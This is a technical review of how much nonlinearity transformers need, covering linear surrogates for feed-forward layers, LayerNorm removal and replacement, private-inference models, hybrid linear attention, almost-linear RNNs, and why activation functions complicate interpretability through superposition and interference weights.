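|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, block 0 | 0.79 | 2.6 |
| GPT-2, block 10 | 0.67 | 5.5 |
| Pythia-160m, block 0 | 0.92 | 52 |
| Pythia-160m, block 10 | 0.86 | 12 |
| llama-160m, block 0 | 0.96 | 76 |
| llama-160m, block 3 | 0.98 | 40 |
| llama-160m, block 10 | 0.56 | 8.8 |

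A surrogate that makes an error e in a layer's output changes the loss by approximately

g · e + ½ eᵀHe

where g and H are the first and second derivatives of the loss with respect to that output. R² depends only on the length of e. The loss also depends on its direction, since an error that later layers ignore costs nothing.

The first term can be positive or negative. Least squares makes the errors average to zero over the text used for the fit, so this term tends to cancel out across tokens unless g and e are correlated. The second term grows with the square of the error, so if a layer adds a vector half as long, with the same R², this term is a quarter as large. A strongly nonlinear layer can therefore be replaced by a linear map with little increase in loss if what it adds is small or later layers make little use of the nonlinear part.

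The opposite happens in block 0 of llama-160m, where every later block depends on a small part of the output that the linear map misses. Adding Whipp's 16 products raised R² by only 0.002 but cut the rise in perplexity from 76 to 43.

Balogh offers another reason, which is that GELU is nearly linear over most of its range because it is close to zero for inputs below −3 and close to the identity above 1. This argument works only for units that stay in one of these regions for nearly all the text. A unit that is off for some tokens and on for others is nonlinear across those tokens, even if it is nearly linear within each region. ReLU, for example, is exactly linear on each side of zero, but two ReLUs can compute XOR.

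A small rise in perplexity after a layer is replaced with a linear map can also mean that the layer does little. Whipp tested linear replacements in two blocks of TinyLlama-1.1B, a larger SwiGLU model. The linear map explained only 4% to 7% of the variance and predicted the median output worse than a constant would. Yet perplexity rose by just 2.9 to 5.1 points from a base of 19.8. Since the map captured so little of the layer's output, the model probably didn't depend much on either block.

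The rise in perplexity from replacing a layer with a linear surrogate doesn't show by itself whether the layer is linear or just unimportant. Deleting the layer would help distinguish the two. Balogh deleted the last feed-forward layer of GPT-2 Small, and perplexity rose by 16.9%. In GPT-2 Medium, replacing the last feed-forward layer with a linear surrogate raises perplexity by 12.3%. If deleting that layer would raise perplexity about as much as it did in the smaller model, the surrogate preserves only about a quarter of the layer's contribution to the loss.

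The increase in loss also varies widely across tokens, which an average doesn't show. For a surrogate at layer 12 of GPT-2 Medium, the median increase per token is 0.003, but the 95th percentile is 0.45, which means that the model's probability for the correct token falls by at least 36% for one token in twenty.

### Deciding where to use the linear path

Because the surrogate barely raises the loss on most tokens, Balogh trained a gate to choose between it and the full layer at each position. The gate is a logistic regression, which compares a weighted sum of the layer's inputs with a threshold. To train it, Balogh labelled a position as safe for the surrogate if its increase in loss was no higher than the median. In the GPT-2 models, gates sent 25% to 56% of positions to the surrogate while raising perplexity by less than 1%, and larger gates did no better.

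This is less impressive than it sounds, because sending a random 40% of positions to the surrogate should worsen performance very roughly 40% as much as sending all of them. In layers 2 to 15 of GPT-2 Medium, full replacement worsens performance by 1.6% to 2.5%, so a random choice would worsen it by about 0.6% to 1%.

Given one safe position and one unsafe one, the gates rank the pair correctly 54% to 61% of the time, which is only a little better than chance. At four of the 23 layers that Balogh tested in GPT-2 Medium, the gated model had lower perplexity than the original, by at most 0.1%. He picked the best of four gates for each layer and evaluated them on 12,000 tokens, so differences this small could be luck.

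In Balogh's tests, a token's identity barely predicted whether it needed the nonlinear layer, although the gates had at first seemed to separate function words such as "the" and "of" from content words. He listed 221 tokens for which the surrogate raised loss by more than 0.05 on average in one set of Wikipedia articles, and he could test 149 of them on other Wikipedia articles. Only 31.5% still met the threshold, and for 26.8% the surrogate did better than the full layer. The correlation between the two sets of articles was 0.04. On LAMBADA, a collection of passages from fiction, it was −0.06. Thirteen properties of each token, including its frequency and part of speech, together explained at most 1.3% of the variation.

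Token identity is a poor guide to the need for nonlinearity, but Balogh's lists can't establish his stronger claim that the need is "fully contextual". A token could qualify with ten occurrences, and one occurrence with an increase of 0.6 is enough to raise the average of ten above 0.05, so many tokens probably qualified by chance. Balogh also trained gates that were given only the token's embedding or only what the earlier layers had added to it, and neither kind predicted the need well. At the last layer, the context gate ranked pairs correctly 60.5% of the time and the token gate 56.7%. At layers 1 and 12, they were less than one percentage point apart.

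In a follow-up, Balogh found a clearer pattern in the last layer of GPT-2 Small. Seven hidden units are active for most tokens, and unit 2123 is usually active only when they aren't. Deleting the layer raises perplexity by 10.1% where all seven are active and by 43.3% where none are. The 10.1% increase means the layer is evidently still useful in the first case, although Balogh calls its contribution there noise. Switching off unit 2123 alone has almost no effect, so its activity indicates where the layer matters more but doesn't cause the difference.

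The pattern doesn't appear in GPT-2 Medium or Large, so it may be specific to GPT-2 Small. *Darkness Visible* (2026) describes the same kind of routing in GPT-2 Small and finds that it develops fully only in the last layer.

### Replacing several layers at once

Replacing many layers with surrogates can raise perplexity far more than the results for single layers suggest. If replacing each of twelve layers independently raised perplexity by 2.5%, the total increase would be about 34%. When Balogh replaced layers 4 to 15 of GPT-2 Medium together, perplexity rose by 246%. Each surrogate was trained on the inputs its layer receives in the intact model, and those inputs change when earlier layers are also replaced. Errors that point in similar directions also reinforce one another. Fine-tuning the rest of the model for 300 steps reduced the increase to 72%.

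Balogh then replaced the layers one by one, starting from the middle and fine-tuning for 50 steps after each. With two layers linear, perplexity was 9.3% lower than in the original model. With five it was back at the original level, with eight it was 20.6% higher, and with all twelve it was again 72% higher.

The fine-tuning text came from the same source as the test text, so the early improvement doesn't show that the model was better off without the nonlinearity. Whipp replaced one feed-forward layer of GPT-2 with a linear map and fine-tuned only that map, which lowered perplexity from the original model's 64.3 to 57.4. As a control, he fine-tuned the original layer for the same number of steps, which lowered perplexity to 43.6.

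Balogh ran a similar control in a longer experiment. He made layers 10 to 13 of GPT-2 Medium linear and fine-tuned the model on Wikipedia text. In the final version, he froze the rest of the model and trained gates that mix the linear and nonlinear paths at those four layers.

| Version of the model | Perplexity | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 23.0 | |
| Four linear layers, before fine-tuning | 27.1 | +17.9% |
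| Four linear layers, after fine-tuning | 19.9 | −13.5% |
| Original layers, after fine-tuning | 19.6 | −14.8% |
| Gated mixture of both paths | 19.0 | −17.3% |

Surprisingly, GPT-2 Medium can lose the nonlinearity in four of its 24 feed-forward layers and, after fine-tuning, have only about 1.5% higher perplexity than an equally fine-tuned original. Balogh concludes that the nonlinear layers were "actively harmful", but then removing them should have lowered perplexity. Only the gated version beat ordinary fine-tuning, and it still uses the nonlinear path for about 36% of the mixture and has parameters that the ordinary model lacks. Its result suggests that adding a linear path can help, at least on Wikipedia text.

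The results are worse on LAMBADA, where perplexity after 2,000 steps of fine-tuning was 38.6% higher than the original model's, and 19.7% higher for the gated version. Balogh attributes this to the fine-tuning, which specialized the model on Wikipedia. But before any fine-tuning, the surrogates had already raised perplexity by 36.7% on LAMBADA, compared with 17.9% on Wikipedia. Surrogates fitted to Wikipedia text seem to work less well on fiction. Whipp's similar profiles across three kinds of text don't contradict this, because he fitted a new map for each.

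### Larger models

Whipp's paper and Balogh's paper on surrogates are both single-author preprints, and the largest model in either has 2.8 billion parameters. Both study Pythia-160M, and that overlap is the closest thing to a replication. The most useful evidence from larger models is about whole blocks, including attention.

In *ReplaceMe*, Shopkhoev, Ali and colleagues (2025) replaced a quarter of the blocks in Llama 3 8B Instruct with one linear map, without retraining the model. They applied the map to the output of the last feed-forward layer before the removed blocks, so they could merge it into that layer's second matrix without adding parameters.

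Deleting a quarter of the blocks raised perplexity on LAMBADA from 3.11 to 2,217. Replacing them with the linear map gave a perplexity of 20.2 when the map was fitted by least squares, and 15.9 when it was chosen to match the direction of the original vectors. The map avoids about three quarters of the increase in loss that deletion causes. This is better evidence for near-linear computation than a small increase in loss after replacement alone, because the deletion result shows that these blocks matter. Even so, perplexity with the map is at least five times as high as in the original model.

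The model with the linear map averaged 63% on six multiple-choice benchmarks, about 90% of the original model's 70%. Guessing would score about 37.5%, so the model kept about 78% of the original's advantage over chance. The model with deleted blocks still scored 58% despite its perplexity of 2,217, so benchmarks like these can miss most of the damage that shows up in perplexity.

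## Training transformers with fewer nonlinear components

When a linear surrogate replaces a nonlinear layer in a trained transformer, the other weights still depend on the original layer. Training the model further after the replacement, or training it from scratch without the nonlinear component, lets the rest of the network adapt and so better tests whether a transformer needs that component. Even then, the model can perform poorly because training was unstable.

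### Normalization can classify by itself

Normalization is nonlinear because it divides by a number that depends on the input. Each output entry therefore depends on every input entry, which is enough to compute XOR. In *On the Nonlinearity of Layer Normalization*, Ni, Guo and colleagues (2024) compute XOR with linear maps and one normalization.

In a simplified version of their solution, the first map turns the bits a and b into the vector (a − b, 1). This is (0, 1) when the bits are equal and (1, 1) or (−1, 1) when they differ. Dividing each vector by its length gives (0, 1), (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). The second entry, which was always 1 before the division, is now 0.71 when the bits differ. Another affine map can then turn 1 into 0 and 0.71 into 1.

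The same method can separate any finite set of examples with two labels. Suppose the network has mapped its inputs to points on a line, and the points 2 and 6 have the same label. Subtracting 4 moves them to −2 and 2. If the network then attaches a second entry of 2 and normalizes, both points have a second entry of 0.71, so keeping only that entry merges them. A point at 3 with the other label ends up at 0.89 and stays separate. Each round merges at least one pair, so m examples need at most m − 2 normalizations, with only three units per layer. (LayerNorm needs the third unit because it also subtracts the mean.)

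The construction in the proof memorizes examples one pair at a time, so we can learn little from it about networks of ordinary depth. Ni and colleagues also trained networks with 256 units per layer to fit random labels on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. The best linear classifier fitted 18.5% of the labels, and linear layers with LayerNorm between them fitted 55.9%. Splitting each layer's units into 32 groups and normalizing each group separately let an eight-layer network fit all the labels.

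An image-recognition network without activation functions, trained on the true labels, reached 62.9% accuracy on new images with LayerNorm and 86.7% with a grouped version of LayerNorm. It reached only 39.3% with batch normalization, which becomes a fixed affine map after training. So a network without activation functions can still be strongly nonlinear if it has LayerNorm.

### Removing LayerNorm from GPT-2

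Trained language models seem to make little use of this ability. Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, removed LayerNorm from GPT-2 Small by fine-tuning it on 500 million tokens. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, a group that includes Heimersheim, then did the same for all four sizes of GPT-2. They replaced each LayerNorm with

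γ ⊙ (x − μ)/σ̄ + β

where μ is still the mean of the entries of x, but σ̄ is a constant, set to the average standard deviation over many tokens. This makes the operation affine. Replacing every LayerNorm at once ruined the model, so they replaced them one by one and fine-tuned after each step. They also penalized differences in standard deviation between positions, because dividing by a constant is almost the same as normalizing if all the vectors have similar standard deviations.

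As a control, they fine-tuned the original models for the same number of steps. The losses on held-out web text were:

| Model | Fine-tuned with LayerNorm | Fine-tuned without LayerNorm | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 3.013 | 3.080 | 6.9% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.739 | 2.764 | 2.6% |
| GPT-2 Large | 2.624 | 2.638 | 1.5% |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) | 2.480 | 2.505 | 2.6% |

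The control matters because all four models without LayerNorm had lower loss on this text than the models OpenAI released. More fine-tuning didn't close their gap with the control, so LayerNorm seems to have a small but lasting benefit.

LayerNorm helps prevent extreme outputs. It gives the final vector a nearly fixed length, which limits how large the logits can become, whereas division by a constant sets no limit. On The Pile, a more varied dataset, GPT-2 XL had an average loss of 130 without LayerNorm, compared with 2.4 for the original. The median losses were close, at 1.09 and 1.01, and 99.9% of tokens had losses below about 49 without LayerNorm, so the rest must have averaged more than 100,000. The problem disappeared when Baroni and colleagues left out sequences containing tokens that never occur in the fine-tuning text, such as control characters.

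LayerNorm also helps the model adjust how confident its predictions are. GPT-2 has a few "confidence neurons" in its last feed-forward layer that affect all logits about equally. Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, but these neurons also lengthen the residual stream vector. LayerNorm then divides by a larger number, which brings the logits closer together and makes the prediction less confident. Holding the three strongest confidence neurons at their average values raised the loss of GPT-2 Medium, but had no effect in the version without LayerNorm.

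That version was also overconfident, with an average gap of 0.034 between its stated confidence and its accuracy. The paper gives 0.0019 for the original model, but the confidence interval is 0.018 to 0.020, so the correct figure is probably 0.019, which would mean the gap nearly doubled.

The clearest gain for interpretability is in direct logit attribution, which measures how much one component, such as an attention head, adds directly to a logit. Researchers usually freeze the final LayerNorm's divisor when using this method. Suppose the final vector is (3, 4) and a head contributed (3, 0) of it. RMSNorm turns (3, 4) into (0.85, 1.13). Without the head's contribution, the vector would be (0, 4), which RMSNorm turns into (0, 1.41). The head's true effect is therefore (0.85, −0.28), but the method gives (0.85, 0) because freezing the divisor ignores the head's influence on it.

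Across the heads of GPT-2 Small, the average error was 49% of the average true effect. Without LayerNorm, the error was zero, which is guaranteed when the last step is affine.

Removing LayerNorm didn't make attribution patching more accurate, although researchers had suspected that LayerNorm was a source of its errors. Attribution patching uses derivatives to estimate what would happen if an activation from one prompt replaced the corresponding activation in another. It is fast but often inaccurate. On 480 prompts in which the model had to work out which of two people was receiving something, the errors were about the same with and without LayerNorm. At least for this task, other nonlinear components must cause most of the error.

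Removing LayerNorm may also change what researchers set out to study. In GPT-2 Medium, the first token's vector normally grows to a length of about 3,600, but without LayerNorm it stays between 300 and 500. The share of heads that give the first token at least 30% of their attention also falls, from 55% to 45%. A circuit found in the modified model might therefore work differently in the original.

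### Replacing normalization with an S-shaped function

GPT-2 learned most of what it knows with LayerNorm in place, so these results don't show that a model could learn as well without it. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers without Normalization*, trained models from scratch with Dynamic Tanh in its place:

DyT(x) = γ ⊙ tanh(αx) + β

Here α is a single learned number. The function acts on each entry separately, so it doesn't need to compute a mean or a standard deviation.

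The choice of tanh came from plots of what LayerNorm does in trained image and speech models. Most inputs fell on a nearly straight line, but the largest ones flattened out into an S-shaped curve. The formula for RMSNorm explains why. If x is one of d entries and the squares of the others add up to R, then x becomes

√d · x / √(x² + R)

which is roughly proportional to x when x is small and approaches √d when x is large.

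Zhu and colleagues trained LLaMA models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens. With Dynamic Tanh, the loss was 0.01 higher than with RMSNorm at the two smaller sizes and the same at the two larger ones. Average scores on 15 benchmarks were identical to three decimal places. The language models needed more tuning than the image models, including different starting values of α for attention and for the other layers.

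Replacing normalization with Dynamic Tanh doesn't make a transformer more linear, because Dynamic Tanh is also nonlinear, but it can help with interpretability. *SCALAR* (2025) used Dynamic Tanh in small language models because it acts on each element separately, which makes it practical to compute the derivatives of a whole feed-forward block.

Zhu and colleagues also tried removing the tanh and keeping only the factor α, which leaves an affine map. Two image classifiers reached 58.5% and 61.0% accuracy before training diverged, compared with final accuracies of 80.3% and 82.5% with tanh. The researchers conclude that tanh's squashing of its inputs is essential for stable training.

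Results with σReparam suggest that transformers don't always need a nonlinear normalization step. σReparam limits the size of the weight matrices during training and leaves the activations alone, so it adds no nonlinear step to the finished model. It reached 82.5% and 83.0% accuracy on two sizes of image classifier, compared with 82.3% and 83.1% for LayerNorm. At least for these classifiers, controlling the weights worked as well as normalizing the activations.

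Later papers look for better elementwise functions. *On the Mathematical Relationship Between Layer Normalization and Dynamic Activation Functions* (2025) derives Dynamic Tanh from RMSNorm and proposes DyISRU, which treats outliers more like normalization does. *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers* (2025) searches a large set of functions and chooses erf(αx + s), another S-shaped curve. This function beat LayerNorm, RMSNorm and Dynamic Tanh on images, speech and DNA sequences. The paper attributes the gains mostly to better generalization, since the function didn't fit the training data much better.

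### Softmax-only models for encrypted text

In private inference, a user sends an encrypted prompt to a company's model, and cryptographic protocols let the two sides compute the answer together without revealing the prompt to the company or the weights to the user. Nonlinear operations account for most of the overhead because they require several rounds of communication. With GPT-2 Small, producing one token from a 128-token prompt takes 8.2 minutes and 25.3 gigabytes of communication.

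In *AERO*, Jha and Reagen (2024) trained versions of GPT-2 Small from scratch on computer code, each with fewer nonlinear components than the last, but kept the softmax in all of them.

| Normalization | Activation function | Perplexity | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| LayerNorm | GELU | 2.69 | |
| LayerNorm | ReLU | 2.76 | +2.5% |
| LayerNorm | none | 3.38 | +25.6% |
| none | ReLU | 2.94 | +9.2% |
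| none | GELU | 3.20 | +18.9% |
| none | none | training failed | |

GELU is slightly better than ReLU with LayerNorm but clearly worse without it. When Jha and Reagen let a model without LayerNorm learn the slope of its activation function for negative inputs, the slope went to nearly zero, making the function nearly identical to ReLU.

One possible reason is that GELU's behaviour depends on the size of its inputs, while ReLU's doesn't. Without normalization, that size can drift during training and change what a GELU layer computes.

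Jha and Reagen explain the difference through the entropy of each head's attention weights,

−Σ_j A_ij ln A_ij

averaged over positions. This is zero if a head puts all its weight on one token and ln 128, or 4.85, if it spreads its weight evenly over 128 tokens. In the models with LayerNorm and an activation function, about 90% of heads were between a quarter and three quarters of the highest value observed. Without LayerNorm, 58% of heads were above three quarters with GELU, but only 23% with ReLU. They call this "entropic overload" and argue that these heads average over too many tokens to specialize.

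The model with neither LayerNorm nor an activation function had two problems with attention. Most heads in early layers spread it almost evenly across tokens, while many in deeper layers put nearly all of it on one token. Researchers call the second problem entropy collapse and regard it as a sign of unstable training. The activations in the last few layers also soon grew too large for the computer to represent.

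Three changes prevented this failure without adding a nonlinear operation to the finished model. Two of them normalize the feed-forward weights and gave perplexities of 3.64 and 3.62. The third gave 3.48 by scaling both terms of the residual addition:

x″ = βx′ + FFN(x′)/α

where α and β are learned numbers for each layer. The earlier failure was therefore a failure of training. The stable model is only 3% worse than the one with LayerNorm and no activation function, so most of the damage compared with the full model seems to come from losing the activation function.

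The feed-forward layers in this model are linear, so Jha and Reagen merged the two matrices in each into one. They could also delete the deepest six of the twelve layers, and perplexity rose only to 3.54. But deleting early ones made training collapse again. This is surprising if only expressiveness matters, because without normalization, the matrices of later layers could absorb most of what a linear layer does. The early linear layers probably matter because they make training easier.

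Finally, they gave each softmax a learned temperature and penalized heads whose entropy was too high. This lowered perplexity from 3.48 to 3.21. That is better than the model with LayerNorm and no activation function, though that model didn't have the temperatures or the penalty. The new perplexity is still 19% higher than the full model's.

The final model, with six feed-forward layers deleted, has a perplexity of 3.25 and needs 4.2 minutes and 6.3 gigabytes of communication per token. Replacing GELU with ReLU in the original model reduces communication to 9.4 gigabytes, which is 83% of the total saving, and raises perplexity by only 2.5%. Someone who cares about quality would probably stop there, or also remove LayerNorm. *Entropy-Guided Attention for Private LLMs* (Jha and Reagen, 2025) develops the same approach further. *AERO* tests only models with fewer than a billion parameters and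 mainly measures perplexity, so it remains unclear how the missing nonlinearity would affect abilities such as learning from a prompt.

### Softmax in a fraction of the layers

Developers of large models are more willing to give up softmax than activation functions, because the compute needed for softmax attention grows fastest with text length. Several recent models use linear attention in most layers and softmax attention in the rest.

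Their linear layers are more elaborate than the plain version, which adds v kᵀ to its memory matrix for every token. Kimi Linear, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, uses Kimi Delta Attention (KDA). *Stuck on "A"* (2026) gives its update rule as

S_t = S_{t−1} Diag(α_t)(I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) + β_t v_t k_tᵀ

The output is S_t q_t. The factors in α_t, all between zero and one, make old information fade, and β_t controls how strongly the new token overwrites what the memory holds for the same key.

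Suppose a program sets x to 3 and later to 5, and both assignments produce the same unit-length key. Plain linear attention adds the values, so looking up x gives 8. With no fading and β_t = 1, the KDA memory returns 5, because the term −k_t k_tᵀ erases the old value before the new one is added. With β_t = 0.5 for the second assignment, it returns 4.

These layers remove the softmax but contain other nonlinear components. In the version that *Stuck on "A"* uses, the model computes α_t and β_t from the current token, passes data through a short convolution and a SiLU, scales queries and keys to length one, and applies a gated RMSNorm. The update is linear in the memory S only when these quantities are held fixed. So mixed models have fewer softmaxes than an ordinary transformer, but they aren't necessarily closer to linear.

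Hybrid models commonly use three linear-attention layers for each softmax-attention layer. According to *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026), Kimi Linear has about that ratio, with an extra softmax layer at the end. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models follow it exactly, with softmax in 10 of 40, 12 of 48 or 15 of 60 layers, depending on the model. Their softmax layers have an elementwise output gate like the one Qiu and colleagues tested. Nvidia's Nemotron-H uses softmax in a smaller share of its layers, at partly irregular intervals. Zamba2 reuses the same attention weights at several depths.

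The approach has also spread to larger models. *DASC* (2026) reports 20 KDA layers in Kimi Linear and 69 in its successor, Kimi K3. Qwen3-Next, an earlier Alibaba model, has a similar linear layer, but all entries of a head's memory decay at the same rate, while KDA can set a different rate for each key dimension.

Even with the better update rule, linear attention is weak at recall. *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026) compares softmax with KDA on four needle-in-a-haystack tests. With texts of about 2,000 tokens, both had nearly perfect scores on the easiest test. On the hardest, softmax's four scores ranged from 89 to 99 and KDA's from 2 to 79. A few softmax layers can look up exact tokens for the whole model. If a quarter of the layers use softmax, the stored keys and values take up about a quarter of the usual space.

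MiniMax, another Chinese company, used the mixture in its MiniMax-01 models of January 2025, with softmax in one layer out of eight, but returned to softmax in every layer for MiniMax-M2 that October.

### Recurrent networks with a few nonlinear units

Mixed models vary the number of softmax layers, while Brenner and Koppe vary the number of nonlinear units inside one layer. They use recurrent networks rather than transformers. These networks have no attention and read a sequence one step at a time, updating a single vector called the state.

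In an almost-linear recurrent network, only P of the state's M entries pass through a ReLU at each step. *Teacher Forcing as Generalized Bayes* (2026) explains that each of these P units can be on or off, which gives up to 2^P combinations, and that the update is linear for any one combination. With three nonlinear units, the network switches between at most eight linear updates, and a researcher can record which one it uses at every step.

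For example, suppose a network must add up a series of numbers between 0 and 100 but ignore any number that arrives with a warning signal c = 1. One ReLU is enough:

total_new = total_old + ReLU(u − 100c)

The linear part stores the total, and the nonlinear unit, a ReLU, controls what is added to it. The ReLU passes the number u through unchanged unless the signal is present, in which case it outputs zero and the total stays the same. A linear network can't do this, because the signal would change the total by the same amount whatever u is.

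Brenner and Koppe found a similar division of labour in trained networks, which often stored information in slowly changing linear units and used the nonlinear ones as switches between linear modes. Their tests, described in the Max Planck Society's *AI benefits from measured non-linearity* (2026), included text classification, image recognition and cognitive tasks from neuroscience. In many tests, partly nonlinear networks did better than both purely linear and fully nonlinear ones.

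The partly nonlinear networks had the clearest advantage when there was little training data. With more data, they were competitive but no longer clearly ahead. Brenner and Koppe (2026), in *Uncovering the Computational Roles of Nonlinearity in Sequence Modeling Using Almost-Linear RNNs*, describe sparse nonlinearity as a useful inductive bias, meaning that it steers training towards solutions that suit the task. This fits these results, since such a bias matters less when there are enough examples to learn from.

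Work on other recurrent networks also suggests that the memory can be linear. *Resurrecting Recurrent Neural Networks for Long Sequences* (2023) reports that removing the nonlinearity from the state update improved accuracy on most tasks in a long-sequence benchmark. The networks kept nonlinear feed-forward layers between the recurrent ones.

Linear updates have also been popular because they are faster to train. A computer can combine successive linear updates in parallel, whereas nonlinear updates normally have to run one after another. *ParaRNN* (2025) presents a way to run nonlinear updates in parallel and reports that fully nonlinear recurrent networks can then compete with modern architectures at scale.

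A few nonlinear units can do more in a recurrent network than in a transformer, because the recurrent network reuses them at every step. Over 100 steps, three units can produce up to 8¹⁰⁰ different sequences of linear modes. In a transformer's feed-forward layer, three ReLUs apply one of at most eight affine maps to each token, and the layer processes each token only once. We therefore can't infer how many nonlinear units a transformer needs from how many are enough for a recurrent network.

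## Why nonlinearity makes a transformer hard to interpret

In the linear parts of a transformer, contributions add up, so each one has the same effect whatever the others are, and a person can study it alone. A nonlinear component makes the effect of each contribution depend on the others.

### Sums over paths

Elhage and colleagues began with transformers that have only attention layers. In a one-layer model with fixed attention patterns and no normalization, the logits at position i are

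W_U W_E t_i + Σ_h Σ_j A^h_ij W_U W_O^h W_V^h W_E t_j

Here t_j is a vector with a single 1 that marks the token at position j, W_E is the embedding, W_U is the output matrix, and h indexes the heads. Each term is a path from a token to the logits. The direct path, W_U W_E, can only reflect which tokens tend to follow the current one, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Every other path goes through one head. Rewriting a product of layers as a sum of paths is called path expansion.

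Multiplying out the matrices along a path gives a table with one entry for each pair of tokens. The table is the same for every text, so it can be used to find mistakes without running the model. Suppose a single head makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely. One table determines how strongly "in" and "at" attend to "keep", and another determines which words become more likely as a result of attending to "keep". The second table doesn't depend on whether "in" or "at" was attending, so the head must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. Elhage and colleagues found many errors of this kind.

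But even a fully linear account can be too big to understand. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each table has 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues compare their understanding of the one-layer model to understanding a giant linear regression, where people know how the method works but can't hold all the weights in their heads.

Adding layers also multiplies the number of paths. Two layers with 12 heads each have 169 paths: one direct, 24 through one head and 144 through two. Twelve such layers have about 23 trillion. Many of these may hardly matter. In the two-layer model that Elhage and colleagues studied, the paths through two heads had little effect on the loss.

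### What one activation function changes

In a one-layer transformer with a feed-forward layer, the input to each hidden unit is still a sum over paths, and the unit's output still has a linear effect on the logits. But the activation function between them prevents the logits from being fully expanded into a sum over paths.

Suppose a ReLU receives 3 from one token and −2 from another, and outputs 1. Removing the first token lowers the output to 0, and removing the second raises it to 3, so by this measure the tokens contribute 1 and −2. Those contributions add up to −1 instead of 1. For this reason, one reader of *The Residual Expansion*, a LessWrong post that writes a whole transformer as a sum over paths, objected that the sum fails once a block is nonlinear.

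The expansion holds among inputs that switch the same ReLUs on and off, but the number of possible on/off configurations grows exponentially with the number of units. Ten units have up to 1,024 configurations, and forty have up to about a trillion. A layer with 512 inputs and 2,048 units, as in the 2017 base model, can have at most roughly 10⁴⁹⁸. Interpreting the layer doesn't require studying every configuration separately, but it does require knowing which units are on. With GELU or SiLU, there is no finite list of configurations because each unit multiplies its input by a factor that varies continuously.

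Ignoring the feed-forward layers would leave out most of the model's parameters, and many attention heads use those layers' outputs or contribute to their inputs.

### More features than dimensions

Activation functions also affect how a network stores information. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks to compress a list of features x into fewer numbers, h = Wx, and then recover it. They compared two ways to do the recovery:

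Linear: x′ = Wᵀh + b

ReLU: x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each feature was either zero or a random number between 0 and 1. The linear network stored only as many features as it had dimensions. With 20 features and five dimensions, it kept the five most important ones. The ReLU network did the same when features were nonzero most of the time, but when they were rarely nonzero, it stored more features than it had dimensions, which is called superposition.

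For example, a network can store two features, x₁ and x₂, in one dimension as h = x₁ − x₂, and recover them as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). If x₁ is 0.8 and x₂ is absent, this correctly gives 0.8 and 0, while a linear readout would give 0.8 and −0.8. If both features are 0.8, they cancel and the network loses both.

If each feature is present with probability p, independently of the other, this arrangement has an average squared error of p²/3. Storing one feature and dropping the other gives an error of p/3. At p = 0.05, the error from sharing the dimension is therefore a twentieth of the error from dropping a feature. With the linear readout, sharing gives an error of 2p/3, twice the error from dropping a feature.

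The trained network arranged five features in two dimensions as a regular pentagon. When one feature has a value of 1, the readouts before any bias or ReLU are 1 for that feature, 0.31 for its two neighbours and −0.81 for the other two. The ReLU removes the negative values. A negative bias can remove the 0.31s, but it also lowers the correct readout, which the network partly offsets with larger weights.

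*Alternative Models of Superposition*, another LessWrong post, describes toy models in which superposition doesn't need a nonlinearity, so the 2022 result depends partly on the task. Storing features is also different from reading them cleanly. The residual stream is a plain sum, but it can hold many overlapping features if later nonlinear units filter out the overlap.

The residual stream probably has to carry more features than it has dimensions, because each feed-forward layer typically has four times as many hidden units as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues point out that halfway through a 50-layer model, the stream connects earlier layers that have about 100 hidden units for each of its dimensions with later layers that have about as many.

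The activation function makes hidden units easier to interpret in one way and harder in another. If someone rotated the residual stream and adjusted every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, the model's outputs would stay the same, so there is no reason to expect a single coordinate of the stream to mean anything. Hidden units can't be rotated this way because the activation function acts on each one separately, which encourages features to line up with units. But the function also filters out interference, which makes it easier for several features to share a unit. Units that respond to unrelated features are called polysemantic. In the 2021 paper, Elhage and colleagues found it hard to form hypotheses about what most hidden units in language models did.

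### Large weights with no useful purpose

Superposition affects both features and the connections between them. In the pentagon, each feature should influence only its own readout, so the ideal weight between two different features is zero, but the actual weights are 0.31 and −0.81. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call connections like these "interference weights". These weights exist because features share dimensions, and they don't help the model.

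In one experiment, Olah and colleagues trained two networks from different random starting points to store 100 features in 20 dimensions. The useful weights were clearly positive in both networks, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. In a more complex toy model, useful and interference weights overlapped in size, so ignoring small weights wouldn't separate them. Olah and colleagues call their note very preliminary. They suggest that interference may be the main obstacle to explaining a model's behaviour on all inputs at once. They write that avoiding it was their main reason for working on attribution graphs, which show what influenced a single output.

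In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for the same problem in a trained transformer. Their model has one layer, 2.9 million parameters and no normalization. Its 4,096 tokens share a 256-dimensional residual stream. They replaced the feed-forward layer with a transcoder (a wider, sparsely active layer that imitates it) and added back the transcoder's errors. Then they multiplied out the paths between tokens, positions, features and logits, which gave 331 million "virtual weights".

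In one of their examples, the model has to predict "E" after "IN" in the word ACETYLCHOLINE. On the direct path, the largest weight from "IN" goes to "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training data. Anyone reading the weights from largest to smallest would start with a connection that only makes predictions worse.

The direct path contains no activation function. The model can tolerate the bad weight partly because of the final softmax, as the formula that Turner and colleagues use for a weight's effect on the output shows. For a weight w to the logit of token j, the effect is approximately

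½ w² · E[s² p_j(1 − p_j)]

where s is how active the source is, p_j is the probability that the model gives to token j, and E is the average over text. With w = 1 and s = 1, this is 0.125 when p_j is 0.5 but only 0.00005 when p_j is 0.0001. A large weight can therefore be nearly harmless if other paths keep its target improbable. The effect of the "utions" weight is about a thousand times smaller than that of the strongest weights from "IN".

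Sorting by effect helps by moving "utions" far down the list and "E" up to second place. Removing the 70% of virtual weights with the least effect raises the loss by only about 0.01, or about 1% in perplexity, and removing 85% raises it by 0.07.

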